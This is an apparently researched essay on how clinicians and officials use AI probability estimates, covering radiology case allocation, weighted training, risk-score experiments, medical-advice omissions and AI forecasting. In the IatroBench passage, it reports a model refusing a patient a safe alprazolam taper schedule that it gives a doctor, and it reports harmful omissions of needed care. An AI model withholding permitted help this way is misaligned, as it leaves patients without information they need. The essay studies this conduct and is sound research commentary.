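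The first version could also lead to the double counting described above, because antibiotic orders were among its predictors. A doctor who suspected an infection and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score, and might then take the resulting alert as independent confirmation. Evaluations have a related problem, because researchers usually identify sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures. When an alert prompts those orders, this can increase its chance of being counted as correct.

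### Dividing cases between AI and radiologists

If doctors are this bad at combining their own judgment with an AI's, perhaps they shouldn't try. Pranav Rajpurkar, a coauthor of the radiology experiment, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol argue for separate tasks for AI and radiologists. The Radiological Society of North America's news article *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes Rajpurkar as saying that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves".

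They propose three arrangements. In the first, the AI prepares the background from the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the image. In the second, the radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, called case allocation, the AI handles some patients alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest. A hospital could switch between arrangements, for instance by having AI review X-rays first overnight and radiologists read them first when they are teaching. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that case allocation is the most promising.

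The radiology experiment supports case allocation but provides little evidence about the other two, since its participants and the AI did the same job. Agarwal and colleagues used their results on airspace opacity to work out who should read each X-ray, given the AI's probability. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and estimated from the participants' recommendations that a needless follow-up was about half as bad as a missed condition, which implies a decision threshold of 33%.

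The best policy rarely combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's judgment. When the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its probability. When the AI was uncertain, a radiologist did better without seeing the probability, so the best policy withheld it. If a missed condition cost less than $100, the AI would read almost every X-ray. No matter how high that cost was, radiologists would read at most 51% of X-rays, mostly without the AI's help. Compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray, the most accurate policy made fewer costly errors and saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

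These savings assume that doctors want to know about one condition at a time. An X-ray on which the AI is confident about the lungs but unsure about the heart would still need a radiologist. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew that the AI had passed on only the difficult cases. The policy also requires the AI's probabilities to mean the same thing at every hospital that uses them. The sepsis cut-offs ranged from 14 to 37 for the same level of sensitivity, which suggests that this may not hold, although the sepsis score was not presented as a probability. With no radiologist looking at the "clear" cases, a hospital would need some other way to notice if the AI started missing conditions.

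Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programs that publish their results and for a certification system that tests both AI's safety and its performance in real clinical work. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents an allocation method that chooses when to consult a person and how to present the AI's output, since the presentation can affect their answer. The method can adapt to a change in the value placed on the expert's time without retraining. In tests that included data on radiologists working with AI, it did about as well as the alternatives or better.

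### Training clinicians to combine the evidence

Giving up on combining the AI's probability with radiologists' judgment also has a drawback, because the radiologists' knowledge was useful even when the AI's probability was available. If radiologists updated perfectly, the best policy would be very different. Even if a missed condition cost $10,000, the AI would handle only 21% of cases alone, and radiologists with access to its probabilities would read most of the others. Agarwal and colleagues see this as a reason to study training.

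The instructions given to the radiologists weren't enough, but they were a weak test of what training can do. The fifty examples paired X-rays with the AI's output, which shows what the AI tends to report. To learn when to believe it, people need feedback on whether it was right. In the dot experiments described earlier, people who got immediate feedback learned to interpret even an overconfident AI within 50 trials. Radiologists would also have to learn how much of the AI's evidence they have already seen for themselves, which is harder. Nobody has shown that feedback can teach this, and in ordinary practice many diagnoses are never definitively confirmed or ruled out. The embolism data show that radiologists respond differently with experience, but don't establish that their judgment improves.

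Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Teaching radiologists how accurate they are may therefore help, and a hospital could do this by tracking their readings, with or without an AI.

Software could also combine the two probabilities. The formula that reached an AUROC of 0.88 used each radiologist's probability from before they saw the AI's, so the radiologist only had to read the X-ray and report a number. Using the formula would save no time, since a radiologist would still read every X-ray. Radiologists might also change what they report. One who thinks the formula gives the AI too much weight could enter 95% instead of 80% to compensate, and the formula would then not be using the radiologist's real estimate.

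## The case for leaving probabilities to machines and values to people

The radiology experiment gives a practical reason to doubt that people can make good use of a machine's probabilities. The fact/value split also rests on a more basic assumption, that an advisor can report a probability without first judging how bad it would be to get it wrong. Philosophers debated this assumption in the 1950s, with scientists in mind as the advisors. Economists have since turned part of the argument into theorems, and researchers have tested whether seeing a number changes people's values.

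### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that ethical judgments are part of scientific work itself, not only of the choice of what to study. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that it is probable enough. How probable is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded, before the first atomic explosion, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

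Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. In Jeffrey's example, a doctor wants to give children a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus, and a vet wants to give the same batch to pet monkeys. If the chance of active virus is, say, 1 in 10,000, the vaccine may be safe enough for the monkeys but not for the children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will give either the doctor or the vet bad advice. Always using the strictest standard doesn't solve the problem, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough. Jeffrey's solution was to give both of them the probability and let each weigh the consequences, which is the fact/value split.

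Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he ranked the objection among the weightiest and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to the theory. He also conceded that real science looks nothing like his account, since electrodynamics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

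### How far Rudner's objection reaches

Jeffrey seems to me to have the better argument about the act of reporting, because people can express a degree of belief without accepting a hypothesis about it.

Someone who offers odds of 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake will hold is expressing a degree of belief, not asserting that 4 to 1 is the correct figure. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the best score from reporting that degree of belief, whatever the stakes.

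But an advisor has to make other decisions before reporting a probability, including when to stop working. Suppose a quick look at a case suggests a probability of 20%, and another week of work might move it to 8% or 35%. Stopping early makes no difference to a surgeon with a decision threshold of 5% or 50%, but it could lead one with a threshold of 10% or 30% to make the wrong choice. An advisor who stops at 20% has judged, perhaps without noticing, that these errors aren't serious enough to justify the extra week.

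Philosophers call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes how philosophers had tried to keep values out of science by separating the discovery of ideas from their justification, where only reason and evidence were supposed to count. Rudner's argument was about justification, so this separation doesn't answer it. Douglas also discusses pathologists who examined liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin. They had to decide whether borderline growths were cancerous before anyone could calculate a cancer rate, and which mistake is worse depends on how one weighs public health against the cost of regulation.

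AI developers face the same problem when they label training data. If they labelled an X-ray as positive whenever the radiology panel's estimate was above a cut-off, a model trained with a 30% cut-off would report higher probabilities than one trained with a 50% cut-off. Each model could still be perfectly calibrated against its own labels.

The form of a report can also force a choice. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends its conclusion, partly by generalizing his assumption about how scientists must communicate their results. On the US intelligence scale, for example, an analyst who thinks the chance of an attack is about 20% has to choose between "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and the safer choice depends on what readers will do with the word.

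The philosopher Gregor Betz defended value-free reporting in 2013 by proposing that scientists hedge their claims until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt. "Between 10% and 30%, if these patients resemble the ones we studied" commits an advisor to much less than "20%" does. Somebody still has to decide which doubts are reasonable, but if a claim is safe enough for every reader's purposes, the consequences of error hardly affect whether to make it. However, heavily hedged claims are less useful. A surgeon whose threshold is 5% or 40% can decide from a range of 10% to 30%, but one whose threshold is 20% cannot.

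Rudner's objection therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. Values influence how carefully an advisor works and what counts as a case, but an advisor who reports a probability of 20% still leaves far more of the decision to the surgeon than one who says "operate".

### What weighting errors does to a reported probability

AI developers can put values into a probability much more directly, by penalizing some errors more heavily during training. A common method starts with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, and multiplies its penalties by weights. If the model reports s, the penalties are

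if the event happens: −w1 × log(s)

if it doesn't: −w0 × log(1 − s)

When the true probability is q, the report with the lowest average penalty is

s = w1 q / (w1 q + w0 (1 − q))

With equal weights, s equals q. With weights of 4:1, the model does best by reporting a 5% risk as 17%, a 20% risk as 50% and a 50% risk as 80%.

If missing a case is four times as bad as treating someone needlessly, the correct threshold for treatment is a 20% risk of disease. A model that builds this weighting into its reports will report that risk as 50%. The advantage is that users can simply act whenever the model reports more than 50%. But the report is no longer the probability of disease. A doctor who takes it literally will tell a patient with a 20% risk that the risk is 50%. A doctor who applies the 20% threshold to the report will treat anyone whose true risk is above about 6%, which counts the seriousness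 of a missed case twice.

Anyone who knows the weights can reverse the formula and recover q, so weighting would do no lasting harm if it changed only what the model reports. Gans argues that it also changes what the model learns.

### Why unweighted training can be better for every user

Gans's argument relies on the fact that sharper predictions can't make a user worse off if the user acts on them correctly. In an example with 100 patients, half have a 10% risk and half a 30% risk, and the doctor assigns a loss of 4 to a missed case and 1 to a needless treatment. The table compares three perfectly calibrated models.

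| Model's predictions | Doctor's decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for half, 30% for half | Treat the second half | 55 |
| 15% for half, 25% for half | Treat the second half | 67.5 |
| 20% for everyone | Either | 80 |

The expected benefit of any single action changes in a straight line as the probability rises. A doctor who always chooses the action with the greater expected benefit follows whichever line is higher, so the graph of the highest achievable benefit bends upward at the threshold where the best action changes. Because this graph is convex, spreading predictions further apart around the same average either increases the average benefit or leaves it unchanged. This is true for any number of actions and whatever their benefits, so the result covers every user who maximizes expected utility.

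Gans's first theorem is that weighted training produces predictions that are less spread out, even after they are converted back into true probabilities. In the model, fine distinctions between cases are hard to learn because data and computing power are limited. Training therefore learns finer distinctions only as long as the scoring rule makes them worthwhile, and weighting can reduce the reward for learning them. In the second theorem, Gans combines this result with convexity to conclude that unweighted training, with costs applied afterwards, is at least as good for everyone.

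The theorems need several conditions. First, weighting must reduce the reward for learning. Gans shows that, with the logarithmic score, this holds across all probabilities only if neither weight is greater than 1. Weights of 1 and 0.25 meet the condition, but weights of 4 and 1 don't, although both pairs lead to the same reports. The second pair is four times the first, which makes every error matter more relative to the effort of learning. In practice, developers would usually offset this by adjusting how far the model moves at each training step, so one can't tell from the weights alone whether the condition holds.

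The theorems also require one model to be more informative than the other overall. They wouldn't apply if weighting made a model better at distinguishing among high-risk patients but worse among low-risk ones. The main results cover only yes/no outcomes.

The guarantee also applies only to users who have no relevant information besides the model's output. A doctor who knows the patient's history might benefit more from a model that is less informative on its own but detects things the history doesn't reveal. The radiologists had other information too, so the theorem doesn't show which kind of training would have served them better.

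### An experiment with weighted training

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested the two approaches on chest X-rays and everyday pictures. They trained some models with one category, such as pneumonia, weighted 99 times as heavily as any other. They trained others without weights and then converted the probabilities with a version of the formula above. They scored both on the weighted penalty, which only the weighted models were trained to minimize, and on the value of the resulting classifications, where higher is better. The table gives averages over five training runs.

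| Category given extra weight | Penalty, weighted training | Penalty, weights applied afterwards | Value, weighted training | Value, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration of the lung | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
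| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Models trained without weights had the lower penalty in every case, even though the other models had been trained on that penalty. Classifications improved less, and not at all for two of the lung and heart conditions. This is unsurprising, because many changes in a probability don't move it across a threshold.

The formula shows why such heavy weights hinder learning. At 99:1, the best report for a 10% risk is 92%, and for a 50% risk it is 99%. A model can therefore avoid most of the penalty by reporting a high number for everyone whose risk isn't tiny, and it gains little by learning to distinguish a 10% risk from a 50% one. Distinctions among very low risks matter more under these weights than in ordinary training, so Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting could help on tasks where the early stages of learning are easy.

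The results support training without weighting errors by how harmful they are, at least when the weights are this extreme. Weights of 4:1 distort the reported probabilities much less and might impair learning less.

### When building in the costs is better

Gans's second theorem assumes that using a probability takes no effort. Gans drops this assumption in a further theorem, in which users can either ignore a tool or attend to it, and attending to it takes more effort when the predictions carry more information.

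In the example with 100 patients, the sharpest model saves the doctor 25 units compared with no model, and the middle one saves 12.5. The sharpest model's predictions carry about four times as much information as the middle one's, by the measure Gans uses, so they require about four times as much attention. If attending to the sharpest model is as bad for the doctor as losing 20 units, the net gain is 5. Attending to the middle model is then as bad as losing about 5 units, which leaves a net gain of about 7.5, so the middle model is better. If attention is twice as burdensome, the doctor will ignore the sharpest model but still gain a little from the middle one.

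This reversal occurs only if users must take the model's output unmodified. Gans points out that a developer could train the model without weights and then display a recommendation or a few risk bands, which would save users' attention without reducing what the model learns. Hospitals do something similar when they choose a cut-off for sepsis alerts.

The road-salting game suggests that simplifying the output may not be enough. Students gained little from an aid that applied the threshold for them, which left them less to work out but also gave them less reason to believe the aid.

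### The proposal for a "Scientist AI"

The most ambitious case for the split comes from AI safety research. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would keep track of uncertainty. People could use the system for research or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the predicted probability of harm is too high. The design for a disinterested predictor described at the start belongs to the same line of work.

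Setting the guardrail's limit is a value judgment, which the proposal leaves to people. But the predictor can't estimate the probability of harm until somebody has defined harm. A drug trial that cures most patients and injures a few may count as harmful under one definition and not under another, and more data won't show which definition is right.

One objection predates the Scientist AI proposal. In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AIs that only give advice would lose out to AIs that act, because the latter are more useful and can learn more by choosing what to do. A Scientist AI might still be valuable as a check on such agents, but it wouldn't replace them unless governments or companies restricted them.

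A programmer can also easily turn a good predictor into an agent. A short program could use it to estimate how likely each of a thousand actions is to achieve a goal the programmer chose, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. The predictor would still have no goals of its own, but the combined system could be as dangerous as any other agent. Keeping values out of the predictor therefore makes a system safe only if the people and software around it are also under control.

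### Whether people's values stay fixed when they see a risk score

The fact/value split assumes that a better probability changes what people believe about a risk but not how much they care about it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this with 2,140 people recruited online in the United States. About half considered whether to detain criminal defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. Both decisions involve more than risk. Detention takes away the liberty of someone who hasn't been convicted, and the loans exist to help people who can't get affordable loans from banks.

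The researchers trained two models on real records, one to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested and the other whether a borrower would default. Their AUROCs were 0.67 and 0.69, similar to those of tools in use. Participants saw a description of the person, and some also saw the model's prediction, rounded to the nearest 10%. Neither model recommended a decision.

To separate beliefs from values, Green and Chen needed to know how risky each defendant or applicant seemed to participants. Asking people to estimate a risk before they decide might make them care more about it, so they had a quarter of participants estimate risks and the rest make decisions. For each defendant or applicant, they used the first group's average estimate as the risk perceived by the second group, calculating it separately for those who did and didn't see the model's prediction. If a prediction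 changes only beliefs, people should make the same decisions at the same perceived risk whether or not they saw the prediction. The table shows what the fitted results imply.

| Perceived risk | Detained, no prediction | Detained, with prediction | Loan rejected, no prediction | Loan rejected, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 24% | 46% |
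| 70% | 81% | 90% | 51% | 75% |

Seeing the predictions made people's risk estimates more accurate in both settings. For loans, it also lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to more approvals. Yet the rejection rate hardly changed (22.1% without the predictions and 23.1% with them), because participants became less tolerant of risk. In simulations, Green and Chen estimated that the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the predictions had changed only people's risk estimates. When the simulations also included the change in how people made decisions, the rate was 23.2%.

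The predictions made decisions about defendants depend more on perceived risk. The simulations suggest this change reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, widening the gap between them by 1.9 points. Both groups spent less time in jail on average, so whether the result is worse overall is a question of values.

Participants don't seem to have noticed the change. Those who saw the predictions expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't.

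### Other explanations for the shift

The fitted curves also give the perceived risk at which half of participants would detain a defendant or reject a loan. This point fell from about 69% to about 53% for loans but barely moved for defendants, from about 46% to about 45%.

The result for defendants may therefore not involve values at all. Without a prediction, some people may put a defendant's risk at 10% and others at 60%, even if the average estimate is 30%, and those with the high estimates will want to detain. If everyone sees the same prediction, their estimates will probably be closer together, and fewer people will want to detain. The same process would raise detention for high-risk defendants. Green and Chen considered whether the predictions had made people more confident in their estimates and found no change in self-reported confidence, but the estimates could still have moved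 closer together.

Greater agreement can't easily explain the loan results, because rejections rose at every level of perceived risk. But the risk estimates came from a separate group of people and may not reflect what the deciders believed. Without a prediction, the estimators put the average risk of default at 38.5%, although only 15.3% of these borrowers had defaulted. People who have little idea of a probability often give a number near the middle of the scale, as many did when interpreting the word "likely" in an intelligence forecast. The deciders, who never had to name a number, may have assumed that most borrowers repay. If so, a predicted risk of 20% might not have reassured them, and might even have worried them.

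Green and Chen reject this kind of explanation because, for almost half of applicants, the predictions would have had to lower the estimators' perceived risk while raising the deciders'. That would be strange if both groups had started with the same beliefs, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they did. Asking the deciders for their estimates after their last decision would have provided a check without influencing the decisions.

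The experiment is a problem for the fact/value split whether or not the participants' values shifted. More accurate estimates of risk did not lead to the decisions that their earlier behavior implied. If their values shifted, the split fails because the number changed the values it was supposed to help them act on. If they didn't, an observer still couldn't have predicted the participants' decisions from their stated probabilities.

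### Evidence from judges and caseworkers

The participants in this online experiment were not officials, and their answers didn't affect any real defendants or loan applicants. Green and Chen cite a study in which 340 judges sentenced a defendant in a hypothetical case. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one. That resembles the stronger response to risk in the online experiment, but the study didn't measure how risky the judges thought each defendant was, so the assessment may have changed only their beliefs about the risk.

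*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes that even the studies that directly estimate how risk scores affect judges rely on observational data or hypothetical cases. It lists an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, reported in *Disparate Interactions*, on how people respond to risk assessments. Observational data, unlike hypothetical cases, involve real decisions, but courts that adopt a risk score may differ from other courts or may change other policies at the same time.

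Officials may also respond to some scores and not others. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle. This could be sensible if middling scores add little to what they already know. But if their threshold for intervening lies in the middle of the range, they are ignoring the scores in the cases where a small change in probability should alter the decision.

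An agency could try to protect its officials' values by having them set a threshold before they see any scores, then comparing their decisions with it. Green and Chen didn't test this, but they cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which having people make their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's modestly improved accuracy and fairness. Explanations and feedback did not improve performance. Setting a threshold in advance would at least make a later change visible, so officials could decide whether they had learned something about the consequences or had only reacted to the score.

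## Who chooses which uncertainties get a number

The two models that Green and Chen tested each gave participants an estimate of a single risk. Neither estimated the chance that a detained defendant would lose a job, or that a rejected loan applicant would keep living with a leaking roof. Participants who wanted to weigh such harms against the risk they were shown had a number only for that risk.

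Selective reporting is the advisor's choice of which outcomes, conditions and sources of error to give a probability. It can change a decision even when every reported probability is perfectly calibrated.

### The choices behind a single probability

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether to have an operation for back pain, and it replies that the operation has a 75% chance of success. That number depends on at least six choices.

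| Choice | Possibilities in this case | Who usually makes it in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Less pain, a return to work, nerve damage | The model, unless the user names one |
| Time horizon | Six weeks or five years | The model |
| Comparison group | Everyone who has the operation, or people of the user's age and health | The model, from whatever the user has mentioned |
| Condition | With the operation, with exercise instead, with neither | The user names the operation, and the model often picks the alternatives |
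| Sources of error | Differences between patients only, or also weak studies and missing facts about the user | The model, and the developer through training |
| Whether to report | A percentage, a word such as "likely", or nothing | The developer shapes the general habit, and the model applies it |

The user could make nearly all of these choices by asking a precise question, such as how many 50-year-olds with a slipped disc have less pain two years after the operation than they would have had with exercise. But asking that requires already knowing a lot about back surgery. With hospital software, the developer and the hospital make most of the choices before any patient arrives, and other people can inspect the settings. A chatbot makes them again in every reply, usually without stating them, so the user may know the percentage but not what it is a percentage of, as with the chance of rain.

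Which uncertainties should get a number depends partly on what the user values. A warehouse worker may care most about lifting boxes again, and a retired person about walking without pain. The same operation could have a 40% chance of allowing a patient to lift boxes again and a 75% chance of allowing them to walk without pain.

### A true report that reverses the decision

Suppose a treatment raises a patient's chance of a cure from 70% to 90% but carries a 30% chance of lasting pain, which the patient would not otherwise have. The patient values a cure at 1 and counts lasting pain as a loss of 0.8. The expected values are

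treatment: 0.90 × 1 − 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.66

no treatment: 0.70 × 1 = 0.70

The patient should decline. But if an advisor reports only the two cure rates, even accurately, the patient will compare 90% with 70% and accept.

If k is how bad the pain is compared with the value of a cure, treatment is better when 0.90 − 0.30k is greater than 0.70, so k must be below two thirds. For a patient who puts k at 0.5, treatment is worth 0.75, which is still more than 0.70, so leaving out the pain does no harm. An advisor that leaves out the pain therefore treats it as less than two thirds as bad as missing a cure, a judgment that belongs to the patient under the fact/value split.

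The treatment has an advantage of 0.20 on cure rates alone. Leaving out a harm reverses the decision if the harm's probability, multiplied by how bad it is relative to missing a cure, is more than 0.20. Lasting pain with a probability of 30% would have to be more than two thirds as bad as missing a cure to reverse the decision, but a harm ten times as bad as missing a cure would reverse it at any probability above 2%. The advisor therefore can't tell from the probabilities alone which harms are safe to leave out.

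The advisor still has to leave something out, since nearly every treatment has dozens of possible side effects and a patient can't weigh them all. Leaving out a harm with a 0.1% chance is easy to defend, because the harm would matter here only if it were 200 times as bad as missing the cure. It is harder to decide whether to include outcomes that would change the decision for only some patients.

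The other choices can have the same effect. If the pain usually starts after a year, a full account of the first six months would also lead this patient to accept.

### What AI systems leave out of medical advice

Recent studies have measured how often AI systems omit actions or information that matter to a medical decision. The studies don't count missing probabilities, but if an AI system never mentions a side effect or a test, it can't give a probability for it either.

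In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 physicians rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. The researchers compared these ratings with the recommendations of 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the advice could have led to severe harm in 3% to 25% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the AI had failed to recommend something the patient needed.

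Omissions also outnumbered errors for 29 of the 30 models in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), but the balance depended on the task. When planning a patient's first tests, the models left out 33.4% of the decisions the researchers were looking for and got 0.3% wrong. When working out how far a cancer had spread, they left out 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong. This may be because the stage of a cancer is a specific question that requires an answer, while a list of tests has no obvious end.

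What a model leaves out can also depend on who seems to be asking. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) uses 22 pairs of matched cases, with one version from a patient and one from a doctor. In one pair, a patient had ten days' supply of the sedative alprazolam left and couldn't get a new prescription in time. Stopping alprazolam suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. It gave the doctor a schedule all five times. Across five models, omissions were an average of 0.38 points worse for patients on a scale from 0 to 4.

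These cases were designed to set caution against helpfulness, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. A second AI judge put the average gap at 0.22 points, and at 0.06 for Claude Opus. Of 551 replies in which the first judge found a harmful omission, the second found none in 477. The second judge's scoring rules were lenient toward replies that referred patients to help they could reach. Whether such a reply leaves something out depends partly on how much one thinks patients should be told directly, so counting omissions requires a value judgment.

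Models seem much less likely to omit facts they have been given. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three facts for a decision and three against it in each of 160 scenarios. The models wrote one neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as attracting customers. The goal hardly changed which facts they included. Even for the most affected model, the balance shifted by the equivalent of about a tenth of a fact. But models tended to put favorable facts earlier and describe them in more flattering terms. Six short facts are easy to fit into a summary, so a goal might affect the selection more when the list is longer. Still, the contrast with the medical studies suggests that models omit things mainly when they have to work out what is relevant themselves.

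### An experiment with withheld predictions

An AI can also calculate a probability and not show it. Designers call this selective prediction and use it to hide predictions that are likely to mislead. Simulations of such systems usually assume that a doctor who gets no prediction will decide as if there were no AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 US clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients who were struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease). A patient could have any combination of the three. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored each disease from 0 to 100. One group saw every score. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to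 you" in place of the scores that were likely to mislead.

The researchers chose which of the AI's scores to withhold based on the correct diagnoses, not on the AI's uncertainty. They withheld the wrong predictions, plus a few correct ones to make the system less perfect, so about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. The table covers only the diseases for which a prediction was withheld.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Patients without the disease who got treatment | Patients with the disease who got no treatment |
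|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in needless treatment but did not reduce the increase in missed treatment. Overall accuracy was not significantly lower than without AI, but the increase in missed treatment was significant. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they first had to acknowledge that it was not. The scores still shown may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases.

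Another possible explanation for the rise in missed treatments is that clinicians became less thorough as the survey went on. They all worked alone on the first three cases, and no group continued without AI. Missed treatments also rose by about the same amount in both AI groups, which is consistent with this explanation. But tiredness alone wouldn't explain why the rise was concentrated among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice (13 points, compared with 2 for the others). That comparison was exploratory, however, and the clinicians who had used such a tool also differed from those who hadn't in age and profession.

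A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. If it withheld every uncertain one, clinicians would lose many correct predictions along with the wrong ones.

Jabbour and colleagues also chose how to display the scores. They set a cut-off for each disease so that the model would diagnose it about as often as it occurred in their data, from 8% of patients for COPD to 31% for pneumonia. They then rescaled the scores so that every cut-off appeared as 50, the midpoint. If the cut-off for a disease was 20%, an estimate of 20% would appear as 50 and one of 10% as about 25. This made the three scores easy to compare, but a clinician who read 50 as a 50% chance would be badly wrong. The cut-offs also reflected how common each disease was, not how harmful each kind of mistake would be, although Jabbour and colleagues note that failing to treat these patients may be worse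 than treating them needlessly.

### AI forecasters on set questions

Forecasting tournaments avoid most of these problems because somebody fixes the outcome, the deadline and the rules for settling the question before anyone makes a forecast. On questions of this kind, AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters. On ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, the best specialized AI systems score 68.8 and the typical superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) scores 68.9, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI systems also held five of the top ten places, including first, in an unfinished contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, considers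 such contests less strict than a head-to-head test.

On ForecastBench, answering 50% to every question scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford cautions that superforecasters and AI systems both score closer to 50 than to 100. He adds that the comparison between them relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later.

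A good answer to the question that was asked may still be of little use. As de Neufville also points out, decision makers often don't know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. They need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely. A minister deciding whether to close schools in an epidemic needs to know how many people will fall ill if the schools close and how many if they stay open. A single forecast of infections doesn't provide either number.

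### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains why even an accurate one may not answer a policy question, using the example of an election and the economy. Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. If it is weak, the opposition has an 80% chance of winning, and there is a 60% chance of a recession whoever wins. If it is strong, those chances are 20% and 10%. Then

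chance of a recession if the opposition wins = (0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 50%

chance of a recession if the government wins = (0.2 × 60%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 20%

Both forecasts are correct, but the election result does not affect the economy. An opposition victory is just a sign that the economy was already weak, so a voter who took the 30-point difference as a reason to support the government would be making a mistake.

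Separate forecasts for weak and strong economies would remove the difference. Alexander suggests that AI could do this for many background factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, too many for human forecasters but not for a machine. But a person or an AI would still have to choose the factors, and leaving out an important one would make the answer misleading again. Alexander knows of one company that tries something similar, but of no studies of how well it works.

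There is less evidence on AI's conditional forecasts than on its answers to set questions, and it is less encouraging. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails the best human forecasters.

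Real events can't fully settle the matter because only one of the alternatives happens. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) therefore used simulated worlds in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They paused eight games of Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilizations, and played each one forward 1,000 times from the same moment to find the true probabilities. Twenty-four language models estimated the chance of an event, received one fact about what happened later in the game, and estimated again. When the fact made a real difference to the probability, the models revised their estimates in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the second estimates were no more accurate than the first.

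No model did better than a formula that ignored the new fact and used the rate of similar events in other games. No model beat such a base rate on the ordinary questions with middling probabilities either, so the problem may be that the models knew too little about how these games develop, rather than that they failed to understand conditions. They also ran on their lowest reasoning settings where the researchers could control this, so the results probably understate what they can do.

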